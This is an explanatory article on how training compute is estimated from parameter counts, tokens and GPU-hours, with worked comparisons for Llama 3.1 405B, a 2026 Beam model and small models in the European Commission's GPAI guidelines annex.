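# GPU-days and parameter counts as measures of training compute

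## Training compute and the figures that papers report

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers use it to compare models of different designs and years, and the EU AI Act and several American laws and bills attach duties to models trained with more than a set number of operations. Papers often omit this number and instead report how many days a set of chips ran, the size of the model, or, for an image generator, the number of steps it takes to make a picture. Readers convert these figures into operations with one of two formulas, whose assumptions suit some models much better than others.

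### Operations, parameters and passes

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. Nearly all of a neural network's operations come from multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running sum. Many chips do this in one instruction, and Asperti, Evangelista and Marzolla (2021) note in *Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations* that some authors therefore count the pair as one operation. Counting this way halves every total. The more common convention is two FLOP per multiply-add. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training runs, uses it in its guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* because chip makers count the same way when they state their chips' speed.

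FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second and measures speed, while FLOP measures the number of operations. A chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for an hour performs 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Authors use both "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" for either quantity, so the spelling doesn't reliably show which one they mean.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its parameters are numbers, often billions of them, that are arranged in layers and adjusted during training. In a forward pass, the model processes tokens through its layers and predicts the next token. The training software compares the prediction with the actual next token, then runs a backward pass, which works from the last layer to the first to compute how each parameter should change to reduce the error. The software updates all the parameters at once after each batch of many tokens.

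### From parameters to operations

A layer with *m* inputs and *n* outputs has *m* × *n* parameters. To process a token, the chip multiplies each parameter by one input and adds the result to the sum for one output, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. A forward pass through all the layers therefore takes about 2P FLOP per token, where P is the total number of parameters.

The backward pass has more to do. For every layer it computes how the error depends on the layer's parameters, which the update needs, and also how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which the calculation for the preceding layer needs. Epoch AI puts the cost of each at roughly one forward pass, which makes 4P. Forward and backward together take 6P per token, and over D tokens of training:

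C ≈ 6 × P × D

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues worked this out for the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and their result has become the standard shortcut.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 23.4 billion active parameters (P) and 23.8 trillion training tokens (D), so the estimated training compute is 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. P includes only active parameters, the ones that take part in processing a given token. Using Beam's total of 501.3 billion parameters would give 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 21 times too much. D includes repeated tokens because the chips must process them again each time. Beam's training data held 13.7 trillion distinct tokens, and the run went over them 1.73 times on average, so counting only distinct tokens would make the estimate 42 per cent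 too low.

The factor of 6 also depends on each parameter doing its multiply-add exactly once per token. Convolutional layers, common in image models, don't meet this condition because they apply the same few parameters at many positions in a picture. Asperti and colleagues timed several layers that each take 327.68 million FLOP and found that their running times differed. A fully connected layer with 12,800 inputs and 12,800 outputs has 164 million parameters. A convolution over a 4 × 4 grid does as many operations with 10 million parameters, using each of them sixteen times. On the same graphics card, the fully connected layer took 6.4 milliseconds and the convolution took 0.45.

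Embedding tables, by contrast, make the parameter count overstate compute. They hold a row of parameters for each entry in the vocabulary, and the chip looks up the row without doing any arithmetic. Kaplan and colleagues left these parameters out of P, while the later "Chinchilla" study counted them, a difference that *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines. The difference is proportionally smaller in larger models. With the vocabulary of 50,257 entries that Kaplan and colleagues used, a model with 12 layers and a width of 768 has 39 million parameters in the table and 85 million elsewhere. At 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the table adds only about 5 per cent to the other parameters.

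The 6P estimate also omits part of attention, the step that relates each token to the tokens before it. That part multiplies tokens by one another without using any parameters, and its compute grows with the length of the text. In the derivation by Kaplan and colleagues, its compute relative to the rest is the text length divided by twelve times the model's width. Their texts were 1,024 tokens long, which gives about 5 per cent at a width of 1,600, and they dropped the term. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, adds an explicit attention term to the 6P. For Beam, which trained on sequences of 16,384 tokens, that term would be some 45 per cent of the 6P if every layer attended to the whole sequence. Five in six of Beam's attention layers cover only the last 512 tokens, which reduces the addition to below 10 per cent. For models of a fixed shape, the attention and vocabulary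 corrections both shrink with size. By the formula in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a model a thousand times larger needs a tenth as much attention compute relative to the rest, and a hundredth as much vocabulary compute.

The formula also applies only when every forward pass is followed by a backward pass and so contributes to an update. When a model generates text only for use in later training, the chips perform about 2P operations per token, with no backward pass. The update itself takes a few operations per parameter, but it happens once per batch, and batches are now huge. In the opening phase of Beam's training, they averaged about 50 million tokens, so the updates added too little compute to matter.

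### From chip time to operations

Many papers give no token count but do report their hardware. The second formula starts there:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips and L is the length of the run in seconds, so N × L is the total chip time. H is the peak performance of one chip in FLOP/s, so N × L × H is the most FLOP the chips could have performed. U, the utilisation, is the share of that maximum that went into useful work on the model.

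Peak performance depends on the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses to store and multiply each number. Chips usually run faster at lower precision, and a data sheet lists a separate peak for each format. Each operation counts the same toward training compute, whatever its format. If a paper doesn't report the format, the value of H is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind the group's database of models, gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on a single V100 chip. Its developers did not report the arithmetic precision, and this alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

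Utilisation falls well short of 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory, for results from other chips, or for a failed machine to restart. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large distributed runs. Even a busy chip may be doing work the model does not strictly require. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results of the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass. A program that repeats the entire forward pass executes 8P operations per token, although the model needs only 6P. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) therefore reports two rates, one for the operations the model needs and one for those the hardware performs. For a trillion-parameter model, using a method that recomputes very little, the rates were 56.3 and 57.0 per cent respectively.

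Developers nearly always publish the utilisation rate based on the operations the model needs. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines it as tokens per second, times the operations one token requires, divided by peak performance. When chips, seconds and peak performance are multiplied by this rate, the peak cancels out and leaves tokens times operations per token, which is the parameter formula. If a developer's two totals agree, this confirms that its chips, days and tokens are consistent with each other, but it does not test whether a token took 6P operations. That test needs a utilisation figure obtained another way.

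Even so, Beam's published figures leave a gap between the hardware estimate and the parameter formula. Reflection AI reports 6,144 GB300 chips, "under four weeks" of training, a 16-bit peak of 2,250 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip, and a utilisation of 21 per cent in steady running and 18 per cent on average. Four full weeks at 18 per cent would come to 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP, 1.8 times the parameter formula's result. The run was shorter than that by an unstated amount, and a length of about 16 days would close the gap. An outsider who did not know the utilisation and assumed the customary 30 to 50 per cent for four weeks would get 1.0 to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is three to five times the parameter formula's result and above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25.

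A GPU-day is one day's use of one graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip on which most developers train. The same formula shows why it is not a fixed amount of compute. Epoch AI likens the unit to measuring a journey in "travel-days" without saying whether the traveller walked or took a car. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) lists 16-bit peaks of 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s for Nvidia's A100 and 989.4 × 10^12 for its successor, the H100. At 40 per cent utilisation, one day on an A100 is 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP and one day on an H100 is 3.4 × 10^19.

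### How the reporting changed

In the 2010s, authors mostly reported the figures they had at hand. The 2012 paper on AlexNet, an image-recognition network, reported five to six days of training on two GTX 580 cards, which is about 11 GPU-days. Google's work on neural architecture search, in which one program designs others, used 800 K40 chips for 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days. OpenAI's Image GPT of 2020 took roughly 2,500 GPU-days on V100 chips. The architecture search used about nine times as many GPU-days as Image GPT but performed fewer operations, at 2 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP against about 8 × 10^21.

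Papers on language models usually printed a parameter count next to each score. In *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales*, Merity, Keskar and Socher (2018) argued that this count is in general "a poor proxy for the complexity and hardware requirements" of a model. In their own experiments on one Nvidia Volta card, a model with 151 million parameters trained in 12 hours, while another with 47 million took 47 hours, partly because the smaller model went through its data 50 times and the larger one 14 times. Speed also depended on the type of network. With the same settings, one design needed 726 milliseconds per batch and another 233. Merity and colleagues considered a parameter count useful when a model has to fit on a small device, or when the count is so high that the model will plainly need substantial resources. They were concerned with speed and hardware, and did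 not propose counting operations instead.

OpenAI did, in the same year. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, expressed the training of well-known systems in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second kept up for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 in all. The original chart caption, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* reproduces, compares the unit to the kilowatt-hour. Unlike a GPU-day it is a true amount, whatever the chip. Amodei and Hernandez counted operations from the design of the network where a paper allowed it, and otherwise worked from chip time, usually with an assumed utilisation of 33 per cent. Where they could, they did both:

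| System | By counting operations (FLOP) | By chip time (FLOP) | Chip time ÷ counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 4.7 × 10^17 | 5.0 × 10^17 | 1.1 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 7.3 × 10^18 | 8.1 × 10^18 | 1.1 |
| DeepSpeech2 (speech) | 2.6 × 10^19 | 2.1 × 10^19 | 0.8 |
| Neural architecture search | 1.9 × 10^21 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 1.5 |

This is a better test than Beam's because the utilisation was a guess from experience, not calculated from the operation count. OpenAI aimed for accuracy within a factor of two to three.

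In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) credited both methods to Amodei and Hernandez and assembled compute figures for 123 milestone systems. They found that training compute had doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months since. Sevilla and others also wrote the Epoch AI guide, which turned the methods into a procedure that anyone can follow and is the basis for most later estimates. They found that the two methods agreed within a factor of 1.7 on a handful of models, and they recommend counting operations where possible because utilisation is hard to guess. Even the most confident entries in the group's database have a 90 per cent interval of a factor of three either way. Dos Santos Ferreira, Paleyes and Lawrence (2026), in *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning*, found that parameter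 and FLOP counts can both be unreliable guides to the energy a model consumes.

### What developers disclose in 2026

Better methods have not led companies to disclose more. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they make public about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The drop in the average is only a rough guide, because the index changed its questions and added companies in between, but individual cases are firmer evidence. AI21 Labs gave a figure of 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 and none in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all scored low, although they release models that anyone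 can download.

Reflection AI's report, from November 2026, gives more detail than most. It includes both parameter counts, the number of tokens with and without repeats, the number and type of chips, and the utilisation. These figures cover pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Reflection AI then ran reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards success, on about 10,500 chips for four weeks. This took about 294,000 GPU-days, compared with at most 172,000 for pretraining. The 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP calculated from the parameter formula excludes reinforcement learning, and the utilisation reported for pretraining can't be used to convert the reinforcement learning GPU-days into FLOP.

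### From operations to capability

To infer what a model can do from a published figure, a reader first estimates the number of training operations and then infers capability from that number. The formulas help only with the first step.

The classic evidence linking training compute to capability again comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who measured loss, the error a model makes in predicting text. They found that loss falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, provided that the developer chooses model size and data well. Ten times the operations then lower the loss by about 11 per cent. The relation was smooth over many orders of magnitude, and it fits OpenAI's view in 2018 that compute per model was the number "most likely to correlate to how powerful our best models are". However, loss does not directly measure skill at a task, still less danger. The relation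 also changes when methods improve. Reflection AI tested each proposed change to Beam's recipe by working out how many operations the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss, and kept the changes that reliably saved operations. Two models with equal training compute can therefore differ in loss because one developer had the better recipe.

When a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI may estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits curves to the scores of models with known compute and estimates the number of operations that would explain the new model's scores. The group advises leaving such estimates out of any study of how compute relates to performance, since they are based on an assumed relation between the two.

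## Llama 3.1 405B, a language model whose figures agree

Few developers publish enough about a large model for an outsider to apply both formulas without guessing. Meta did so in July 2024 for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of its three downloadable Llama 3.1 language models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, gives 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion training tokens, a utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent and a total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's model card *Llama 3.1 8B*, a fact sheet that accompanies the download and covers all three sizes, lists 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100 chips for the largest.

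Llama is a dense model, so every token passes through all of its layers' parameters and the total parameter count can go straight into the parameter formula. To keep training as stable as possible, Meta chose this design over a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks.

### Counting the operations

Multiplying 6 by 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens gives 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, which rounds to Meta's published total of 3.8 × 10^25. The match is weak evidence that the total is accurate, since Meta probably used the same formula. Meta's paper also describes 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP as the budget the team used to choose the model's size, so the total seems more like a planned figure than a measurement from the chips.

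*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), compares the formula with a more detailed count that allows for the length of the training texts. The detailed count is 4.06 × 10^25. The formula's figure is about 6 per cent lower because it omits part of the attention computation. The ratio of this part to the rest of the compute is the text length divided by twelve times the model's width. Llama's width is 16,384, and for most of the training the texts were 8,192 tokens long, which gives a ratio of 1/24, or about 4 per cent. Near the end, Meta trained on about 800 billion tokens in longer texts, up to 131,072 tokens, where the ratio is two-thirds. If 95 per cent of the tokens require an extra 1/24 and 5 per cent require an extra two-thirds, the total rises by 7.3 per cent, to 4.07 × 10^25, and the longer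 texts account for nearly half of the increase.

This sum probably overstates attention a little. Meta lengthened the texts in six stages, so not all of the 800 billion tokens came in texts of the full length. Its software also prevented tokens from attending to other documents in the same sequence. The total also depends on how attention is counted. NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for one sequence of 8,192 tokens in its benchmarking instructions for the model, 9 per cent more than the parameter formula gives. NVIDIA's figure is close to the result of counting attention between every pair of tokens, although a language model relates each token only to those before it, which is half as much work.

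The token count is also ambiguous by about 5 per cent. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the long-text stage in one passage as following the 15.6 trillion tokens, and in another as part of the final stages of pretraining. If the stage's 800 billion tokens were additional to the 15.6 trillion, the parameter formula would give 4.0 × 10^25.

This matters little for Llama, but only because Meta kept long texts to a small share of the training. Doubling the length of a text doubles the attention computation for each token and quadruples it for the whole text, and Meta gave this as its reason for leaving long texts until the end. If all 15.6 trillion tokens had been in texts of 131,072 tokens, the run would have needed 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the parameter formula would have missed 40 per cent of it. Erben and colleagues recommend the parameter formula in most cases, and a more detailed one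 if developers begin to train mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

### From GPU-hours back to utilisation

At their 16-bit peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s, H100 chips would perform 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP in 30.84 million chip-hours. The parameter formula's 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP is 35 per cent of this maximum, and the detailed count is 37 per cent. Meta reports higher utilisation: 43 per cent on 8,192 chips and 41 per cent on 16,384, falling to 38 per cent on 16,384 with the longest texts.

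The 37 per cent is probably the better figure to compare with Meta's. Meta reports 380 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip in the long-text stage. If that rate left out attention, the chips would have been running at up to 630 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 64 per cent of peak. That is above the 20 to 60 per cent that Erben and colleagues consider usual for language models, so Meta must have included attention, at least in that stage.

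Most of the remaining gap looks like time when the chips weren't training. On 16,384 chips with ordinary texts, each chip ran at 400 × 10^12 FLOP/s. At that speed, the operations in the detailed count would take 28.2 million GPU-hours, or 91 per cent of the hours on the model card. That is consistent with Meta's statement that useful training filled more than 90 per cent of the elapsed time.

One failed chip can force the whole job to restart. Over 54 days, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, or about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused 78 per cent of the unexpected ones. If the run lost a full tenth of those 54 days, each interruption took up 17 minutes on average. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures lowered Llama's utilisation by only about 1 per cent. If that is right, most of the lost time came from something else,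 such as planned maintenance, saving copies of the model or restarting the job, but Meta doesn't break down the lost time by cause.

The model card is also unclear about exactly which hours it includes. Meta defines them as the total GPU time "required for training each model", without itemising restarts or fine-tuning, the later training that turns the model into an assistant. The fine-tuning updates are unlikely to matter. Erben and colleagues estimate that one such stage for Tülu 405B, a model of the same size from the research institute AllenAI, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, tens of thousands of times less than Llama's pretraining. Producing the fine-tuning data takes more compute, because Meta typically generated between 10 and 30 candidate answers for each prompt and kept the best. Including any hours from fine-tuning or data generation in the total would lower the implied utilisation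 even if pretraining were just as efficient.

Because published utilisation rates usually come from the operation count, this agreement mainly shows that Meta's figures are consistent with one another.

### GPU-hours without the utilisation

If Meta had published only the GPU-hours, chip type and number format, the compute estimate would depend on the assumed utilisation. 30.84 million H100 hours come to 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 20 per cent utilisation and 6.6 × 10^25 at 60 per cent. The uncertainty would grow if the number format or chip type were also missing. An H100 is twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, and an A100 has less than a third of an H100's 16-bit speed.

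| What the reader knows about the 30.84 million hours | Lowest estimate (FLOP) | Highest estimate (FLOP) | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips, 16-bit | 2.2 × 10^25 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 3 |
| H100 chips, 16-bit or 8-bit | 2.2 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 6 |
| A100 or H100 chips, format unknown | 6.9 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 19 |

When the chip and format are known, the error is tolerable for many purposes. The parameter formula's result sits near the middle of the range, and the default utilisation of 30 per cent that Epoch AI suggested for large language models in 2022 would have given 3.3 × 10^25, which is 13 per cent too low. The whole range lies above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and utilisation would have to fall to 9 per cent to bring the estimate below it. In the last row of the table, by contrast, the estimates range from below 10^25 to above 10^26.

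Utilisation can vary widely within one company, as the two smaller models on the same card show. Meta trained each on about 15 trillion tokens and lists 7.0 million H100 hours for the model with 70 billion parameters and 1.46 million for the one with 8 billion. The parameter formula implies utilisation of 25 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter model and 14 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter one. Attention takes a larger share of the computation in smaller models, which explains part of the shortfall but not most of it. Meta does not explain the rest. Applying the largest model's 35 per cent to the smallest model's GPU-hours would overestimate its training compute by a factor of two and a half.

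### Why chips fall short of their peak

Chips in a large run wait for one another as well as for data from memory. Meta divided Llama's layers into 16 groups and placed each group on different chips, so that a batch of text moved through the groups in order, one piece after another. The chips holding the last group are idle until the first piece reaches them, and those holding the first group are idle at the end while the last group finishes.

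Meta gives the idle time, relative to the working time, as (S − 1) / (V × M). S is the number of groups along the line, V is the number of separate blocks of layers each group holds, and M is the number of pieces in the batch. More pieces keep the line full for longer. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 chips, it kept the batch at 16 million tokens and shared it among twice as many copies of the line, so each copy received 16 sequences instead of 32. If each sequence is one piece, the ratio of idle to working time doubles. Meta attributes the fall in utilisation from 43 to 41 per cent to these smaller batches. Midday heat also slowed the chips and contributed to a daily variation of 1 to 2 per cent in training speed.

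Recomputing activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, lowers the reported utilisation even though the chip stays busy. Developers do it to save memory. The backward pass reaches the first layers last, so their activations must otherwise stay in memory longest. For Llama, one set of 16,384 16-bit numbers per token and layer takes up 34 gigabytes for a text of 8,192 tokens. Each layer produces several such sets, and the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100 must also hold the chip's share of the parameters. Meta spread the load over many chips. Developers who still run out of memory can recompute activations.

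Repeating the whole forward pass would have required Llama's chips to execute 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP for 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training. If the chips had still executed operations at 41 per cent of their peak, the utilisation that developers normally report would have been 31 per cent. Measuring the chips' activity directly would have overstated the model's training compute by a third. Meta avoided repeating the forward pass for texts of 8,192 tokens by clearing data from memory as soon as the program had finished with it. The European Commission's counting rules determine whether repeated operations count towards the EU AI Act's threshold.

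### The two methods across other models

Multiplying Llama's GPU-hours by the reported 41 per cent gives 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 1.2 times the parameter formula's result. This difference is smaller than the average of 1.4 times (standard deviation 0.68) that Erben and colleagues found when they compared the two methods on 23 models from Epoch AI's database. They also report an R² of 0.897, which measures how closely the paired estimates follow a line. R² is a poor guide to the error for a single model, because it rises when a sample includes both very small and very large models.

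Erben and colleagues also state that the methods differ by a factor of two at most, and cite Epoch AI's guide. But Epoch AI compared only a handful of models, and concluded that estimates "tend to be" within a factor of two. The 23 pairs also appear to break the stricter limit. Erben and colleagues divide the higher estimate by the lower, so no ratio can be below 1. If none were above 2 either, an average of 1.4 would allow a standard deviation of at most about 0.5, reached when 60 per cent of the pairs agree exactly and the others differ by a factor of two. The standard deviation is 0.68, so at least one pair differs by more than a factor of two. Agreement within a factor of two is a reasonable expectation for a well-documented model, but it isn't guaranteed.

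The sample probably also makes the methods look more accurate than they are. Erben and colleagues could include only models with all the inputs to both formulas, which few developers disclose. Epoch AI records the number of chips for only 860 of the 3,731 models in its database (23 per cent), and the chip count is just one of the inputs. Where a developer publishes its utilisation, the hardest input to guess is already known. OpenAI's 2018 comparison mostly used an assumed utilisation, so it avoided this problem, but it covered only a few systems.

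Access to the utilisation figure also helps explain why Erben and colleagues, unlike Epoch AI, mainly recommend the hardware method. They are advising regulators, who could ask the developer for its records and would not need to see the model's design or data. The developers of models such as GPT-4.5 and Claude disclose far less than Meta did, so an outsider may have to guess the inputs to both formulas.

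## Small models in the European Commission's annex, where fewer parameters took more computation

Llama 3.1 405B has a high parameter count and took a great deal of compute, so either number gives roughly the right impression of the other. Among small models the two can point in opposite directions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI cover. In the annex, the Commission estimates the training compute of eight widely used models with roughly one billion parameters, partly to justify its criterion of 10^23 FLOP for calling a model general-purpose. It does not name them. Model B generates images, and the other seven are language models:

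| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 | 3.3 | 870 | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| G | 2.6 | 10 | 3,800 | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| F | 2.5 | 12 | 4,800 | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| E | 1.7 | 36 | 21,000 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| D | 1.5 | 18 | 12,000 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| H | 1 | not given | – | 6.5 × 10^23 |
| C | 0.6 | 36 | 60,000 | 1.3 × 10^23 |

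The Commission used the parameter formula for every language model except H, which it converted from GPU-hours. Model A has the most parameters but took the least compute. Model C has less than a sixth of A's parameters but took 1.7 times as many operations. Among the six models with token counts, the model with more parameters took less compute in nine of the 15 pairs, so ranking them by parameter count is slightly less accurate than ranking them at random.

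Compute depends on parameters multiplied by tokens, and in this list the token counts vary elevenfold while the parameter counts vary sixfold. When two models train on the same number of tokens, the one with more parameters takes more compute. Models C and E both trained on 36 trillion tokens, and E has 2.8 times the parameters and took 2.8 times the compute. IBM's *Granite 3.0 Language Models* (2024) describes two models with 2.5 billion and 8.1 billion parameters, each trained on 12 trillion tokens. The smaller one matches Model F in both parameters and tokens and is probably the same model.

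### More text for smaller models

Until a few years ago, a reader could reasonably expect a bigger language model to have had more training data. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that a fixed amount of training compute gives the lowest loss at about 20 tokens per parameter, so parameters and tokens should increase in proportion. Putting D = 20P into the parameter formula gives 6 × P × 20P, or 120P². Doubling the parameters then quadruples the compute, and a list of models sorted by parameter count is also sorted by compute. Under this rule, Model A would have taken 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP and Model C 4.3 × 10^19, a fortieth as much.

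*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the Chinchilla study's main results hold even when sizeable errors are deliberately introduced into the model sizes behind them. Developers of small models depart from Chinchilla's ratio because it gives the best model for a given amount of *training* compute and ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta trained its smaller models "for much longer than is compute-optimal" because they then perform better than compute-optimal models that take the same amount of compute to run.

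Generating a token takes about 2P operations, which is 1.2 × 10^9 FLOP for Model C and 7.6 × 10^9 for Model A. If the two were equally good, C's lower compute per token would offset its extra training compute after about 8.5 trillion generated tokens. Small models also need less memory. Meta built its smallest models to fit on phones, and IBM designed Granite partly for use on customers' own machines. When a device's memory limits the number of parameters, any extra training compute has to go into more tokens.

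Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that, among language models anyone can download, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. By August 2025, recent models used about 20 times Chinchilla's ratio. Large models tend to stay closer to it. Epoch AI lists 26 tokens per parameter for Nemotron-4 340B and 96 for Qwen2-72B, both from June 2024, and Llama 3.1 405B had 39. Model C's 60,000 tokens per parameter is 3,000 times Chinchilla's ratio. IBM's Granite 4.2 models of 2026 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, according to Kili Technology, a data-labelling company. That is about 5,000 tokens per parameter for the version with 3 billion parameters.

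With Model C's compute, a developer following the 20-to-1 rule would have trained a model of 33 billion parameters on 660 billion tokens. Two models trained with equal compute can therefore differ in parameter count by a factor of 55. The larger model should also reach a lower loss, because the rule is meant to minimize loss for a given amount of compute. Model C's position in the table therefore probably overstates its ability compared with a model trained under this older rule.

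The parameter formula leaves out part of the computation in attention, so the Commission restricts it to "large" models, which it defines as having many more parameters than a twelfth of the text length in tokens. This looks like a mistake, because Kaplan and colleagues, whom the Commission cites, derived that condition for the model's width, which is much smaller than its parameter count. Under the Commission's wording, Model C would count as large even if it trained on texts of a billion tokens. Model F, if it is IBM's, has a width of 2,048 and trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, so the omitted part of attention adds roughly a sixth to the formula's result, which is too little to explain the order of the table.

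### One dataset, 164 times

Model G's developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens by running through a dataset of 61 billion distinct tokens 164 times. The dataset has 23 distinct tokens per parameter, so someone who knew only its size would conclude that the developer had followed Chinchilla almost exactly. Counting each distinct token once gives 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP, which is too low by a factor of 164, a far larger error than the same mistake causes for Beam.

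The model usually learns less from a token on the hundredth pass than on the first. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *On AI Scaling*, the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters is also about 2.5 times higher when data repeats 60 times. That would be around 50 tokens per parameter, far below the 3,800 Model G processed.

### Model H and its 370,000 GPU-hours

The Commission took the figure of 370,000 hours on H100 chips from Model H's model card. It multiplied those hours by the chip's peak 16-bit throughput and by an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent, the rate it also assumed for the image generator, Model B. The result, 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, is the highest of the eight.

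Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, the model card for a small language model released in September 2024, lists 370,000 hours on the same type of chip and 1.23 billion parameters. Model H is therefore very probably Llama 3.2 1B. The card also gives a token count of "up to 9T tokens", which the Commission did not use. With 9 trillion tokens, the parameter formula gives 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, about a tenth of the Commission's 6.5 × 10^23. Since 9 trillion is a maximum, a lower true count would widen the gap. Matching the Commission's figure would take nearly 90 trillion tokens.

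On the lower figure Model H drops from first place in the table to last, and falls below the 10^23 criterion.

An earlier draft, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (April 2025), included the kind of check that would have revealed this. It estimated the training compute of one language model, with 1.1 billion parameters, by both methods. The calculation from its parameters and 3 trillion training tokens gave 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP. The calculation from its 35,000 hours on A100 chips gave 2.1 × 10^22, using the 56 per cent utilisation reported in the model's documentation. The Commission later dropped the small models that non-commercial groups had trained for research, and raised the proposed criterion from 10^22 to 10^23. In the final annex, no model has two estimates, and both utilisation figures are assumptions.

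The assumed 50 per cent also fails for other small models with published hours. NVIDIA's *Small and Mighty*, an announcement about Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, gives 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which match Model A, and a training time of seven days on 512 H100s. Here are that model and three of Meta's:

| Model | H100-hours | Hours at 50% utilisation (FLOP) | Parameter formula (FLOP) | Implied utilisation |
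|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion) | 86,000 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 7.5 × 10^22 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million | 2.6 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 460,000 | 8.2 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 11% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 370,000 | 6.6 × 10^23 | 6.6 × 10^22 | 5% |

If the Commission had estimated Model A's compute from GPU-hours as well, the estimate would have doubled. A regulator's choice of method can therefore change the order of the list.

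### Where the missing operations could be

Five per cent is far below the 20 to 60 per cent that Erben and colleagues consider usual. Either Meta's chips were unusually inefficient on this run, or they spent much of the time on work the parameter formula leaves out.

Attention and fine-tuning explain little of the gap. For Llama 3.1 8B, NVIDIA counts 4.74 × 10^14 FLOP per text of 8,192 tokens, including attention, or 20 per cent more than the parameter formula gives. Attention's share would be somewhat larger in the 1B model, but Meta extended Llama 3.2 to long texts only after pretraining. When Meta later prepared a compressed version of the 1B model, the additional training, including a full round of fine-tuning, took about 1,300 GPU-hours.

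A better candidate is the use of teacher models. According to Meta's release announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), the small models learned partly by distillation. Two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, supplied logits, which are scores for the possible next tokens, and the small model trained to match them. Running the larger teacher would take 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, while training the small model takes 7.4 × 10^9.

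The model card seems to rule this out, because it lists 86,000 hours of "logit generation" in a separate column. The card's overall figure of 916,000 hours is the sum of 370,000, 460,000 and 86,000, which confirms that the teachers' hours come on top of the training hours. But 86,000 hours is not enough to pass 9 trillion tokens through the 70-billion-parameter teacher. That would take 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the chips could have done at most a quarter of it at their peak 16-bit speed, or half at their peak 8-bit speed. Either this teacher scored only part of the data, or some of its work took place within the hours that Meta lists as training, and the card doesn't show which.

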